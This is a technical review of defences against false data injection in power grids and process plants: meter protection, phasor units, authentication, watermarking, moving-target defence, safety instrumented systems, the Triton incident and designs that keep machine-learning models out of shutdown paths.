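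Operators can protect the most important parts of the grid first. *Graphical Methods* proves that a group of protected meters defends chosen angles if and only if those meters alone determine the angles. For example, an operator could begin with the angles at heavily loaded substations and extend the protected area over several years. A poorly chosen sequence can leave most of the state exposed until the work is nearly finished.

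Finding the smallest suitable group is a hard computing problem. An earlier method might have taken years on a 57-bus grid. The approximate method in *Graphical Methods* solved a 300-bus case in seconds, with results close to the best possible.

A second detector could reduce the number of protected meters. *Protection Against Graph-Based False Data Injection Attacks on Power Systems* (2023) looks for the smallest set of protected meters that forces false data to create unusually large differences between neighbouring buses, which the second detector can detect. This guarantee is weaker because it covers one type of attack, and the paper leaves protection against a broader range to future research.

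The main objection is cost. Protection can mean guards, video monitoring or tamper-proof communications at many remote sites. Morgenstern and Routtenberg (2020), in *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of False Data Injection Attacks*, add that new hardware takes a long time to install and can introduce new vulnerabilities. They consider protected measurements, phasor units and moving-target defence all impractical. That seems too strong for a gradual programme, and they were arguing for their own software method. But a minimal set of protected meters has no spares, so if one fails or an intruder compromises it, the guarantee no longer holds.

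### Phasor measurement units

A phasor measurement unit directly measures the voltage and phase angle at a bus. It timestamps each measurement precisely, usually using GPS, so that a control centre can compare angles measured at the same instant in distant substations. An estimator can then check its calculated angles against the measured ones.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana and Yau, 2018) cites earlier research showing that phasor measurement units at well-chosen locations can make it impossible for false data to evade the residual test. As with protected meters, an intruder can't shift an angle without contradicting a trustworthy measurement of it. The 2023 paper on graph-based attacks treats the two defenses as interchangeable. After its method selects the buses to defend, an operator can either secure the power meters there or install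 phasor measurement units.

All of this holds only if the intruder can't also falsify the new units' data. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues assume that every phasor unit is under attack. A unit that sends its measurements through the same compromised substation computer as the old meters would add precision but little independence.

*Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that phasor units may also be vulnerable to false GPS signals. Timing errors cause errors in the measured angle, so the clock needs protection too. Because of this vulnerability and their high price, the units are most attractive where an operator wants them for other reasons and can give them a separate communication path.

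### Authenticated messages

Authentication protects readings in transit. Two devices can share a secret key instead of using the digital signatures described earlier. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from each message, and the receiver uses the same key to check the code. Including a time or a serial number in the message lets the receiver reject old messages that an intruder sends again.

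Message authentication would stop many of the intruders that researchers assume in their studies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the intruder replaces readings between the substations' terminal units and the control centre. If the terminal units authenticated their messages and kept their keys safe, those false readings would never reach the estimator. The protection wouldn't depend on a detection threshold or on how realistic the false data looked.

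The evidence for authentication comes from cryptography rather than detection experiments, and it applies only to data travelling between the device that creates the authentication code and the device that checks it. A compromised device therefore remains a problem. Creating the code close to the sensor protects more of the route but requires more of the expensive upgrades that have already discouraged operators.

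The results on meter protection suggest that an operator who can't upgrade everything could start by authenticating a group of readings that determines the most important part of the system's state. A random selection of the same size might leave that part exposed.

### Watermarked commands

Watermarking checks whether a reading reflects the controller's current commands. The controller adds small random variations to its commands and records them. A genuine reading should show the effects of those variations. A recording from last week shows the effects of last week's variations, so it should fail the test even if it looks normal. None of the 11 detectors in the sodium-loop study flagged replayed readings, a weakness that watermarking would address.

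In a simple model of a tank, let *y*ₜ be the level at time *t*, *u*ₜ the ordinary valve command and *w*ₜ the watermark, with an average of zero. The next level is

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *αy*ₜ + *β*(*u*ₜ + *w*ₜ) + *v*ₜ

where *α* and *β* describe the tank and *v*ₜ is random noise. The software predicts the next level without the watermark and multiplies the prediction error by *w*ₜ:

*w*ₜ(*y*ₜ₊₁ − *αy*ₜ − *βu*ₜ)

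Over many samples, the average of this product approaches *β* times the watermark's variance for genuine readings and zero for old readings, because old readings are unrelated to the current watermark.

The main drawback of the watermark is that it disturbs the process. If its effect on the level is only a tenth as large as the noise, it takes about 900 samples, or 15 minutes at one sample a second, for the expected average to reach three standard deviations above zero. A larger watermark would work faster but would disturb the process more and could increase wear on the valve.

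There is little direct evidence here for industrial plants and large grids. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues describe related experiments that tried to expose hidden attacks using the electronic converters that connect solar panels and batteries to a grid. One study changed a converter's control settings in a microgrid, a small local network, and another used converters to add small voltage signals to a distribution system. Transmission grids and water plants respond very differently from these systems.

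Watermarking's main weakness is that it tests only readings that respond measurably to the altered command. It also depends on keeping the random variations secret, and operators may reasonably object to deliberately disturbing a hazardous process.

### Moving-target defence for the grid itself

Operators can also change the grid's electrical properties so that an intruder's knowledge of them becomes outdated. Some transmission lines have devices that adjust their reactance, which helps control where power flows. Changing the reactance changes the table *H*, so false data based on the old table may no longer fit the new one.

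Li and colleagues give an example of three buses connected in a triangle that shows how this works. If all three lines have equal reactance, their power flows satisfy

*P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0

If the operator halves the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2, the relationship becomes

0.5*P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0

Errors of 20, 30 and 10 MW in the three flows satisfy the first equation, because 20 − 30 + 10 = 0. They leave a 10 MW mismatch in the second equation, and the residual test can detect this mismatch if it is large enough compared with the noise.

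Changing line reactances at random isn't enough. Lakshminarayana and Yau showed that some random changes leave much of the old false data undetectable, and they derived conditions under which all of it becomes detectable. A grid may not have enough adjustable lines to meet those conditions. Even if it does, Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that noise can keep the detection rate low.

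Changing the reactances also moves the grid away from its cheapest operating point. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the extra expense to an insurance premium, which the operator pays whether or not an attack occurs. Larger changes generally make more false data detectable but cost more. They can also increase power losses and affect voltage stability.

A newer method improves on this trade-off. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) trains a generative model on many good plans for changing the reactances. The model then generates several different plans based on the current state of the grid. Xiao and Weng tested it on the IEEE 118-bus grid, with adjustable devices on about a fifth of the lines and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

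| Method | False data detected | Extra cost per hour | Time to find a plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimisation balancing detection and cost | 95.7% | $5,300 | 19.5 s |
| Optimisation for the hardest-to-detect errors | 93.8% | $8,900 | 16.7 s |
| Neural estimate of cost | 94.4% | $12,900 | 0.8 s |
| Xiao and Weng's generative model | 98.5% | $1,700 | 0.6 s |

The new method was the cheapest and also detected the most, so part of the expense in earlier work probably came from poor plans. Using the defence all year at these average rates would still cost an operator about $15 million with the new method, compared with $46 million with the cheapest older one.

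The 98.5% applies to false data calculated from the old reactances. The simulated errors were also large, moving each state variable by at least a tenth of its range, so smaller errors would probably be harder to detect. About 6% of the generated plans did not produce a workable power flow, so software would have to check each plan before using it.

An intruder might eventually learn the new settings from their effects on the readings. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite research in which learning a 14-bus grid took about 500 to 1,000 measurements. With measurements 5 to 10 seconds apart, that would take between 42 minutes and 2.8 hours. They suggest changing the reactances about once an hour. That is slightly too infrequent for the fastest case, though a larger grid might take longer to learn.

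Xiao and Weng add that an operator who repeatedly uses similar plans may become predictable, so their model offers alternatives. The alternatives also help when normal operation makes some devices unavailable. With about 20% unavailable, at least one of the generative model's plans was still usable in about 80% of cases, compared with about 25% for the optimisation method that produces only one plan.

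## How safety shutdown systems work and how false data could affect them

Safety instrumented systems automatically stop a process when it becomes dangerous, whatever the cause. But they also rely on measurements, so false data could prevent a necessary shutdown or cause an unnecessary one.

### From the sensor to the valve

Suppose a vessel normally holds gas at a pressure of 10 bar, and an ordinary controller keeps it there by adjusting an inlet valve. If the controller fails and the pressure reaches 15 bar, a separate shutdown valve should close and cut off the supply. This is a safety function, a task that the safety instrumented system performs in response to a particular hazard. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, use a similar vessel to explain the three parts of a safety function:

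- **Sensors** measure the pressure.
- **The logic solver**, usually a dedicated computer, compares the readings with the limit and decides whether to act.
- **The final element** carries out the decision. Here it is the shutdown valve, but for a motor it could be a circuit breaker.

The function works only if all three parts do. If a sensor is stuck at 10 bar or the valve is stuck open, no shutdown occurs when a hazard exists, which is called a failure on demand. If a sensor shows 16 bar when the pressure is 10 bar, it may cause a spurious trip, an automatic shutdown when no hazard exists.

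For some faults, designers can choose whether the system fails dangerously or safely. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a valve that loses its hydraulic supply. The loss is dangerous if the valve needs that supply to close. If the supply instead holds the valve open, losing it closes the valve, which stops production but leaves the vessel safe.

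A spurious trip is obvious immediately, but a dangerous fault can stay hidden for months. A valve that has stuck open looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it or the pressure rises. Self-tests find some faults, and maintenance crews check for the rest at fixed intervals, but their tests can miss faults too. For example, applying pressure directly to a pressure sensor won't reveal a blockage in the small pipe that connects it to the vessel.

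### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards, IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart IEC 61511, define four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that a plant rarely needs, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
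| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

If the vessel's pressure reached 15 bar once every ten years on average, a SIL 2 function with a failure probability of 0.005 would fail to respond about once in 2,000 years. For functions that a plant needs often or continuously, the standards use the probability of a dangerous failure per hour instead.

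For a single component, engineers can estimate the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) with a simple formula:

PFD ≈ *λτ*/2

Here *λ* is the rate of dangerous faults that self-tests miss, and *τ* is the time between manual tests. The formula divides by two because a hidden fault lasts, on average, half the test interval. With 0.02 such faults a year and one test a year, the PFD is 0.01. But the probability rises from nearly zero after a test to about 0.02 just before the next one, so a function can meet its target on average and still miss it for part of the year.

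These calculations mainly describe equipment that wears out or breaks at random. IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate the probability of random hardware failures, but deals with systematic failures, such as software errors or a valve installed backwards, mostly through good design and procedures. Hauge and colleagues disagree with this approach because systematic failures can make up most failures, and their method estimates both kinds. They write that manufacturers often predict failure rates at least ten times lower than those observed in service, partly because the predictions exclude systematic failures.

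There is no comparable failure rate for attacks by an intruder. The estimate of one failure in 2,000 years assumes that high pressure doesn't make a fault in the safety function more likely. An intruder could raise the pressure and disable the function together, so multiplying the probabilities of the two events would be meaningless. Frequent testing is also less reassuring, because an intruder could interfere with the function the day after a test. A SIL 3 rating is good evidence that a function resists ordinary faults, but it doesn't measure security.

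### Two-out-of-three voting

Many plants measure a critical pressure with three sensors and shut down if at least two of them exceed the limit. Suppose each channel, meaning a sensor and its connection to the logic solver, fails to report high pressure with probability *p* = 0.01. If the channels fail independently, the probability that two or three fail together is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003

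This is more than 30 times better than a single channel. Voting can also prevent spurious trips. In the table, each channel is also assumed to have a 0.01 probability of falsely showing high pressure at a given moment.

| Shutdown rule | Failure on demand | Spurious trip |
|---|---:|---:|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two sensors | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Both of two sensors | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
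| Two out of three sensors | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With two sensors, a plant can reduce one problem only by making the other worse. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both.

In practice, failures aren't fully independent. The same technician may calibrate all three sensors wrongly, or cold weather may freeze all three connecting pipes. Engineers call this a common cause failure. If a tenth of each channel's failures are common to all three, the probability of a common failure is 0.001, and each channel has a 0.009 probability of failing independently. The probability that the group fails is then approximately

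0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012

That is four times the earlier result, and the common cause accounts for about four fifths of it. Adding more sensors of the same kind would barely help, because the 0.001 from the common cause would remain. If the plant has only one shutdown valve, with a failure probability of 0.01, the whole function has a failure probability of about 0.011, which is only in the SIL 1 range.

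False data can act as a common cause. If all three readings pass through one device or link that an intruder controls, all three can show 10 bar while the real pressure is 16 bar. Neither voting nor comparing the sensors helps in this case, because the false readings agree, as in the earlier example of three meters on one power line.

Voting helps if only one reading is false, because the two correct sensors can still stop the process. The logic solver can also report the disagreement. Operators should respond quickly, because if one channel is stuck at a low value, both of the others must work to stop the process. The probability of failure on demand is then about 0.02, higher than with a single healthy sensor.

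### False data that hides a hazard

Whether false data can prevent a shutdown depends on where it enters the system. If it affects only the operators' screens, the safety function still receives the true pressure. If it reaches the ordinary controller, a falsely low reading may cause the controller to let in more gas. That creates a hazard, but a safety function with its own sensors should still close the shutdown valve at 15 bar.

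The worst arrangement is for the controller and the safety function to share a sensor or data path. The same false reading could then both make the controller raise the pressure and stop the safety function from responding. A separate sensor prevents this only if its data also travels separately. Deceiving an anomaly detector does not disable the safety function unless the safety function depends on the detector.

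A plant may also have protection that doesn't use data. A mechanical pressure relief valve opens because the gas pushes against it, so false readings don't affect it. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) recommends such valves, along with barriers to contain hazardous material and remote locations for dangerous equipment. It also notes that safety logic built from relays is less exposed to cyberattack than a programmable controller.

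Mechanical protection can also fail, for mechanical reasons. At a BP Amoco plastics plant in Georgia in 2001, solidified plastic blocked the vent line of a vessel, and pressure built up inside. When workers tried to open the vessel, the cover blew off and the hot plastic killed three of them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* criticises the plant's analysis of the vessel's hazards. Relief valves and vents help protect a plant against false data, but the plant still needs to maintain them and check that they suit the material in the vessel.

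### False data that causes a shutdown

Engineers often call a fault that causes a spurious trip a "safe failure", because it moves the process towards its safe state. Hauge and colleagues warn that such failures still have consequences. The plant loses production, may have to burn off gas, and then has to restart.

Starting up a plant is dangerous because staff must perform many unusual steps while temperatures and pressures are changing. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. This estimate is old, since it relies on a 1992 collection of large property losses. A 2010 study of refineries found that half of incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

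The BP Amoco accident happened 12 hours after workers tried to start the unit. In 2008, an explosion killed two people at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia while staff were restarting a unit after a long outage. The plant had installed a new control system but had not tested and calibrated the equipment or trained the operators adequately.

A plant can also be dangerous while it stays shut down. At a First Chemical plant in Mississippi in 2002, steam leaked through closed valves for weeks, heating chemicals left in an idle column. The column exploded and injured three workers.

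None of these accidents is evidence about false data, and the estimates above include planned startups. Restarting after a spurious trip could be easier because no equipment has been replaced, or harder because the process stopped at an inconvenient point in its operation and nobody knows why. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown and a thorough safety review before restarting.

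Repeated spurious trips can also make a failure on demand more likely, because staff may be tempted to bypass a safety function that keeps stopping production for no apparent reason. A bypassed function won't respond to a real high reading. Even without an intruder, crews sometimes leave a function bypassed after maintenance, which Hauge and colleagues list as a typical human error.

### Protection relays on a grid

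Power grids use protection relays for a comparable job. A relay measures current and voltage, and if it detects a fault such as a short circuit, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the affected line or machine. Relays act on local measurements, so false measurements inside a substation could directly affect their operation, while false data sent from the substation to the control centre does not.

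Relays follow different rules from plant safety functions. North American grid companies report misoperations, cases in which protection didn't work as intended, to NERC, which sets the continent's reliability standards. Unlike plants, they don't assign safety integrity levels. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes quarterly expert reviews of these reports for one region.

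WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* gives a misoperation rate of 4.55% for western North America, the lowest in five years. Its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025, when incorrect settings were the most common cause. These rates aren't comparable with a probability of failure on demand, because most misoperations are unnecessary trips.

There were six failures to trip or slow trips in that quarter. WECC considers a failure to trip more severe than an unnecessary trip because the fault stays on the grid longer and equipment farther away has to disconnect it. But an unnecessary trip can be more harmful on a grid than in a single plant. When a relay disconnects a line, the power moves to other lines, and when it disconnects a generator, the grid loses the generator's output and any help it gave in controlling voltage.

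The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was not a cyberattack, but it shows that generator disconnections can contribute to a blackout. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, a 49-member expert panel identified many interacting causes, including poor voltage control, oscillations and generator disconnections. Power Magazine reports that the panel found some generators disconnected too early because their high-voltage protection was set below the required limits. Some did so instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief rise in voltage pass.

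The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), recommended reviewing these settings to prevent further incorrect disconnections. If false data made many relays or generators disconnect at once, the grid could face a similar problem. The N-1 rule might not help, because it only prepares a grid to lose any one element.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware known as Triton. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) and E&E News identify the plant as Petro Rabigh, although Jeffries and colleagues write that nobody has confirmed the victim's identity. The malware altered the logic solvers' programs rather than the sensor readings, so the attack was not false data injection. It also involved no learned detector.

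The intruders entered the company's business network through a badly configured firewall, then moved to the plant's control network and the safety system. Jeffries and colleagues criticise the plant for not properly separating the safety system's network and for security practices that let outsiders reprogram the controllers.

On 2 June 2017, the intruders accidentally shut down one safety controller, which stopped operations. The manufacturer's specialists tested the controller at the plant and in a laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the specialists blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

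At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers started a safety shutdown. E&E News reports that the control-room engineers saw nothing abnormal on their screens or in the plant. Redundant processors in the controllers had compared their programs and found a mismatch, so the controllers brought the process to a safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to errors in the malware. This time, investigators discovered the intrusion.

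The intruders probably did not intend the shutdowns. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that they designed the malware to let the refinery operate unsafely while appearing normal. The British government's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (OFSI, 2022) likewise refers to evidence that the August shutdown was inadvertent and that the intruders were trying to disable the safety systems and cause a highly dangerous event, possibly an explosion. If so, the plant's spurious trips resulted from an unsuccessful attempt to cause a failure on demand.

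Redundancy helped in this case, even though the same malware affected six controllers. But the FBI's explanation suggests the plant was also lucky, because the check caught a mistake by the intruders. Without that mistake, the safety system might have failed when the plant needed it.

The attack injured nobody and caused no physical damage, but the August shutdown lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. This seems far too low for a complete ten-day shutdown, because E&E News reports that the company's annual sales are more than $9 billion, or over $1 million an hour. E&E News also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which could explain some of the difference.

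After the August shutdown, the intruders broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded, according to the FBI. The US indictment alleges that in 2018 they also tried and failed to break into the computers of an American company with similar refineries. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian state research institute that it held responsible, and Britain did the same in March 2022. On the day of the British sanctions, the United States announced charges, which remain allegations, against one of the institute's employees.

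The manufacturer released a corrected controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that plants were still using older versions and that a similar attack could target other makers' systems. It recommends that plants:

- keep safety systems on isolated networks, and use one-way connections if other systems need their data;
- connect the computers that engineers use to program the controllers only to the safety network;
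- lock the controllers in cabinets and regularly check the position of the physical keys that control whether anyone can change their programs;
- show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode.

These are sensible precautions, but the official accounts don't show how many plants have adopted them. Jeffries and colleagues add that staff should learn to consider a cyberattack when investigating a fault in a safety system, and have a plan for calling in outside specialists. Doing this at the Saudi plant could have exposed the intruders in June instead of August.

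## Keeping machine learning out of the shutdown path

The Triton intruders tried to disable shutdowns by changing the programs in the safety controllers. If shutdown decisions relied partly on a learned model, an intruder might prevent a shutdown by feeding the model false data, without changing any program. The possible harm depends on how engineers connect the model to the safety function.

### Four ways to connect a model

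Take the gas vessel from the previous section, where a conventional safety function closes a shutdown valve at 15 bar. Engineers add a model that reads many measurements and estimates whether the vessel is in danger. They could use it in four ways:

- **Advice:** the model informs the operators but has no connection to the valve.
- **Request:** either the model or the conventional function can close the valve.
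- **Veto:** the valve closes only if the conventional function detects a hazard and the model agrees.
- **Replacement:** the model alone decides.

Suppose the conventional function fails on a fraction *p* = 0.005 of demands, and the model independently misses a fraction *q* = 0.10 of them. In the request design, both have to fail to prevent the shutdown, so the probability of failure on demand is *pq* = 0.0005. In the veto design, either failure prevents the shutdown, so the probability is *p* + *q* − *pq* ≈ 0.10. The replacement design also has a probability of 0.10, even if its sensors and valve never fail.

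For spurious trips, suppose the conventional function causes one every ten years and the model wrongly detects a hazard once a year.

| Design | Failure on demand | Failure on demand if an intruder deceives the model | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Request | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| Veto | 0.10 | 1 | Almost 0 |
| Replacement | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

With one demand every ten years, the advice design would fail to stop the process about once in 2,000 years and the request design about once in 20,000. The veto and replacement designs would fail about once a century, or at every demand if an intruder deceived the model. These figures assume the false data reaches only the model. If it also reached the conventional function's sensors, all four designs could fail.

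A 10% miss rate is optimistic for a model under attack, since even detectors trained to resist altered inputs usually missed at least a quarter of altered attacks. At a 30% miss rate, the request design's failure probability would rise to 0.0015 and the veto design's to about 0.30. A poor model makes the request design less useful, but it can't make a failure on demand more likely than it would be with the conventional function alone.

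The veto design nearly eliminates spurious trips, which are expensive and lead to risky restarts. However, to keep the probability of a failed shutdown below 0.01, the limit for SIL 2, the model could miss no more than about 0.5% of demands. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 600 independent hazardous events, all of which the model would have to recognise. The SWaT dataset contains only 36 attacks. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the model could recognise false data an intruder had designed to fool it.

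The request design has the opposite problem, because a false detection can shut down the plant. Limiting false trips to one a year, at one sample every 30 seconds, would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a million samples, which is far better than published detectors achieve. The sodium-loop study set its detectors to produce about three false alarms a day, and connecting one of them directly to a shutdown valve would make the plant unusable. An intruder could also cause trips by feeding the model false data that indicates a hazard.

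A model's advice can't close a shutdown valve or hold it open, but it can mislead operators. If the model flags a pressure sensor as faulty and an operator bypasses the safety function as a result, the advice has in effect disabled the shutdown. A plant can reduce this risk by requiring evidence from outside the model before anyone bypasses a safety function.

### Separate sensors and valves

The tenfold improvement in the request design also requires the model to have its own sensors, wiring and shutdown valve. For example, the conventional function's failure probability of 0.005 might consist of 0.003 for the valve, 0.0015 for the sensors and 0.0005 for the logic solver.

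| What the model shares with the conventional function | Failure on demand |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 0.0005 |
| The valve | 0.0032 |
| The valve and the sensors | 0.0045 |

Most of the benefit of adding the model disappears if it uses the same valve as the shutdown system, because neither can stop the gas when that valve is stuck. If they also share sensors, the model reduces the probability of failure by only about a tenth. A second valve might therefore be a better investment than the model.

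Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) explain in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that a second channel should be as independent as possible of the channel it checks. They add that engineers should build the two channels differently, because identical channels are likely to share design errors.

Separate sensors help against false data only if their signals also travel separately, as is true with an ordinary controller. If the model and the safety function still share a reading, such as the temperature of the incoming gas, falsifying that reading can affect both.

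### The case for machine learning in safety functions

A model could give earlier warning than a fixed limit. Suppose a fault makes the vessel's pressure rise by 0.1 bar a minute, so that it takes 50 minutes to go from 10 to 15 bar. A model that detected the trend after 10 minutes would give operators 40 minutes to act. If they fixed half of these faults in time, the safety function would be needed every 20 years instead of every ten, and it would fail to stop the process once in 4,000 years instead of once in 2,000.

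This is a substantial benefit, but it doesn't require any control over the valve. If an intruder suppressed the warnings, the rate of accidental failures would return to one in 2,000 years, and the conventional function would still respond at 15 bar.

The argument that some hazards have no fixed limit is harder to answer. In a chemical reactor, for example, the temperature and pressure might each be within their usual range while their combination shows that a reaction is getting out of control. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that engineers often use AI where the physics is too complex for a scientific model. There, a conventional function might not detect the danger at all.

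Machine learning is attractive for hazards that are hard to describe because their physics is not fully understood, but models for these hazards are also the hardest to test. TR 5469 warns that training can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. A plant that has never had a runaway reaction has no recordings of one, so its engineers would have to train and test the model on simulations, which depend on the same incomplete understanding of the physics.

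Engineers can sometimes study what a model has learned, confirm that it makes physical sense, and program it into the safety function as an ordinary rule, so the model itself doesn't have to run in the plant. TR 5469 describes this approach, though it notes that the parameters of neural networks are often too complex to analyse. For the reactor, the rule might be a formula that combines temperature and pressure. Where this approach works, it seems clearly better than giving the model control of the valve, because engineers can test the rule like any other safety software.

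Traditional safety rules don't permit AI-based algorithms in safety circuits. Klüver and colleagues also argue in favor of AI because an AI channel would differ from the conventional one and so might not fail in the same situations. This argument supports the request design but not the replacement design, which removes the conventional channel.

### Keeping intruders out of the safety system

An advisory model needs data from the plant but doesn't need to send anything back to the safety system. A data diode can enforce this one-way flow in hardware, with only a transmitter on the safety side and only a receiver on the model's side. An intruder who takes over the model's computer can't use this link to reach the safety controllers.

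Guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025 recommends a push-based design, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the plant's network. It also recommends one-way transfers where data has to reach business networks. A push-based connection is less secure without a data diode, because the software that sends the data may still accept replies.

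One-way flow doesn't protect the data after it leaves the safety zone. An intruder could alter the copy that the model reads, and the model's output would then mislead the operators. A display wired directly to the safety sensors would let them check that output.

The request design needs a signal into the safety system, so it can't rely on one-way flow alone. The safest signal is probably a single electrical contact that is either open or closed. An intruder who controlled the model's computer could use the contact to stop the plant but not to change a program or a limit. A network connection for the same request would expose much more.

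The model also shouldn't be able to change the 15-bar limit, bypass the safety function or alter its program. This may become harder to guarantee, because CISA expects manufacturers to sell more devices with built-in AI that can change how equipment is controlled. The agency advises operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain these features and let operators disable them.

The receiving equipment has to enforce the restriction, because an intruder could remove one that exists only in the model's software. This is difficult on networks without authentication, which are the majority, according to CISA's 2026 guidance on zero trust. Zero trust requires devices and users to prove who they are, wherever they are on the network.

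A model with no write access can still lead an engineer to make a bad change. CISA suggests putting the model's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, which at least ensures that somebody else reviews them.

Old plants may not be able to adopt all of this. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* quotes John Strand, who owns a security company, as saying that operators can't isolate some old systems without causing serious operational problems. This is a good reason not to add a model to the safety functions of such systems, since the isolation that would limit the damage may be impossible.

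### Output limits and backup controllers

Some operators may want a model to control the process itself, for example by adjusting the vessel's inlet valve to save energy. A conventional program can then limit the model's commands, perhaps by keeping the valve between 20% and 60% open. This blocks extreme commands, but 60% may still be too far open when the pressure is already high.

The limits can instead depend on the state of the process, but they then have to allow for delays. If the pressure is rising by 0.2 bar a second and the valve takes 5 seconds to close, the pressure could rise by another 1 bar after the command. To keep the pressure below 15 bar, the system would have to act before it reaches 14 bar. TR 5469 describes methods from control theory for calculating a region in which the process stays safe under worst-case commands. It also warns that overly strict limits leave the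 model with no useful choices.

State-dependent limits still rely on measurements. If a false reading shows 10 bar when the pressure is 14 bar, the program will allow commands that are unsafe at 14 bar.

Another measure is a simple, verified backup that takes over when the model fails. In the design described in TR 5469, a monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs and switches to the backup if it finds a problem. The backup can be a conventional controller or can just turn the power off. This protects against failures the monitor recognises, such as a command outside the safe range or readings unlike any in the training data.

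The monitor may not detect a mistake that looks normal. TR 5469 notes that classifiers are often wrong with high confidence, and that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. If the monitor uses the same false data as the model, an intruder may be able to defeat both.

The arithmetic also shows that switching is a poor design for a shutdown. Suppose the model misses 10% of demands, the monitor recognises 90% of those misses, and the backup is the conventional function with a failure probability of 0.005. The overall probability of failure is

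0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.005) ≈ 0.0105

This is twice as high as with the conventional function alone, and about 20 times as high as with the request design, which uses the same conventional function all the time. Switching makes sense for ordinary control, where two controllers can't both set the same valve. In a shutdown, either system can close the valve, so there's no reason to leave the more reliable one on standby.

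Experts disagree about whether a person should supervise the model. Myklebust and colleagues present a design based on TR 5469 in which a human supervisor, supported by separate monitoring software, oversees the model and its updates. They argue that the supervisor would increase trust in the system. TR 5469 is more cautious and gives the example of a driver who takes over from an autonomous car because it seems too slow, unaware of ice on the road. Both positions are reasonable for different tasks. A person can decide whether a retrained model is ready for use, but can't be the last protection for a vessel that may reach its limit in seconds.

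### What the safety and security standards cover

Klüver and colleagues explain that functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 deal with accidental faults, while the IEC 62443 series on industrial cybersecurity deals with intentional ones. Misleading a model with false sensor data involves both, because an intentional act outside the safety system causes a failure inside it when the system is needed.

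In a SANS Institute survey of 330 professionals, only 23% said their organisation included cyber risks to industrial systems in its safety assessments (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). At the other organisations, a safety assessment would probably include the 0.10 for the veto design but not the 1.

Established safety standards give little guidance on machine learning. In 2022, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, said that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI. TR 5469 adds that some safety standards explicitly forbid the use of AI.

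IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, organises work on a safety function into a life cycle from hazard analysis to decommissioning. According to Myklebust and colleagues, a function with a learned model would need extra phases for preparing data, training, testing the trained model, monitoring it for drift and deciding when to retrain. Existing safety standards don't cover those phases. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside safety functions to be rare and see more immediate uses for it in supporting work, such as checking a new hazard analysis against earlier ones or classifying equipment failures.

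TR 5469 was written to help fill this gap. It sorts uses of AI into levels, which correspond roughly to the four designs.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | Replacement, veto, or a request that the plant relies on |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but only for tasks such as diagnostics | None |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | None |
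| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Advice, or a request that only adds protection |
| D | Unable to affect the safety function because of separation | Advice with complete isolation |

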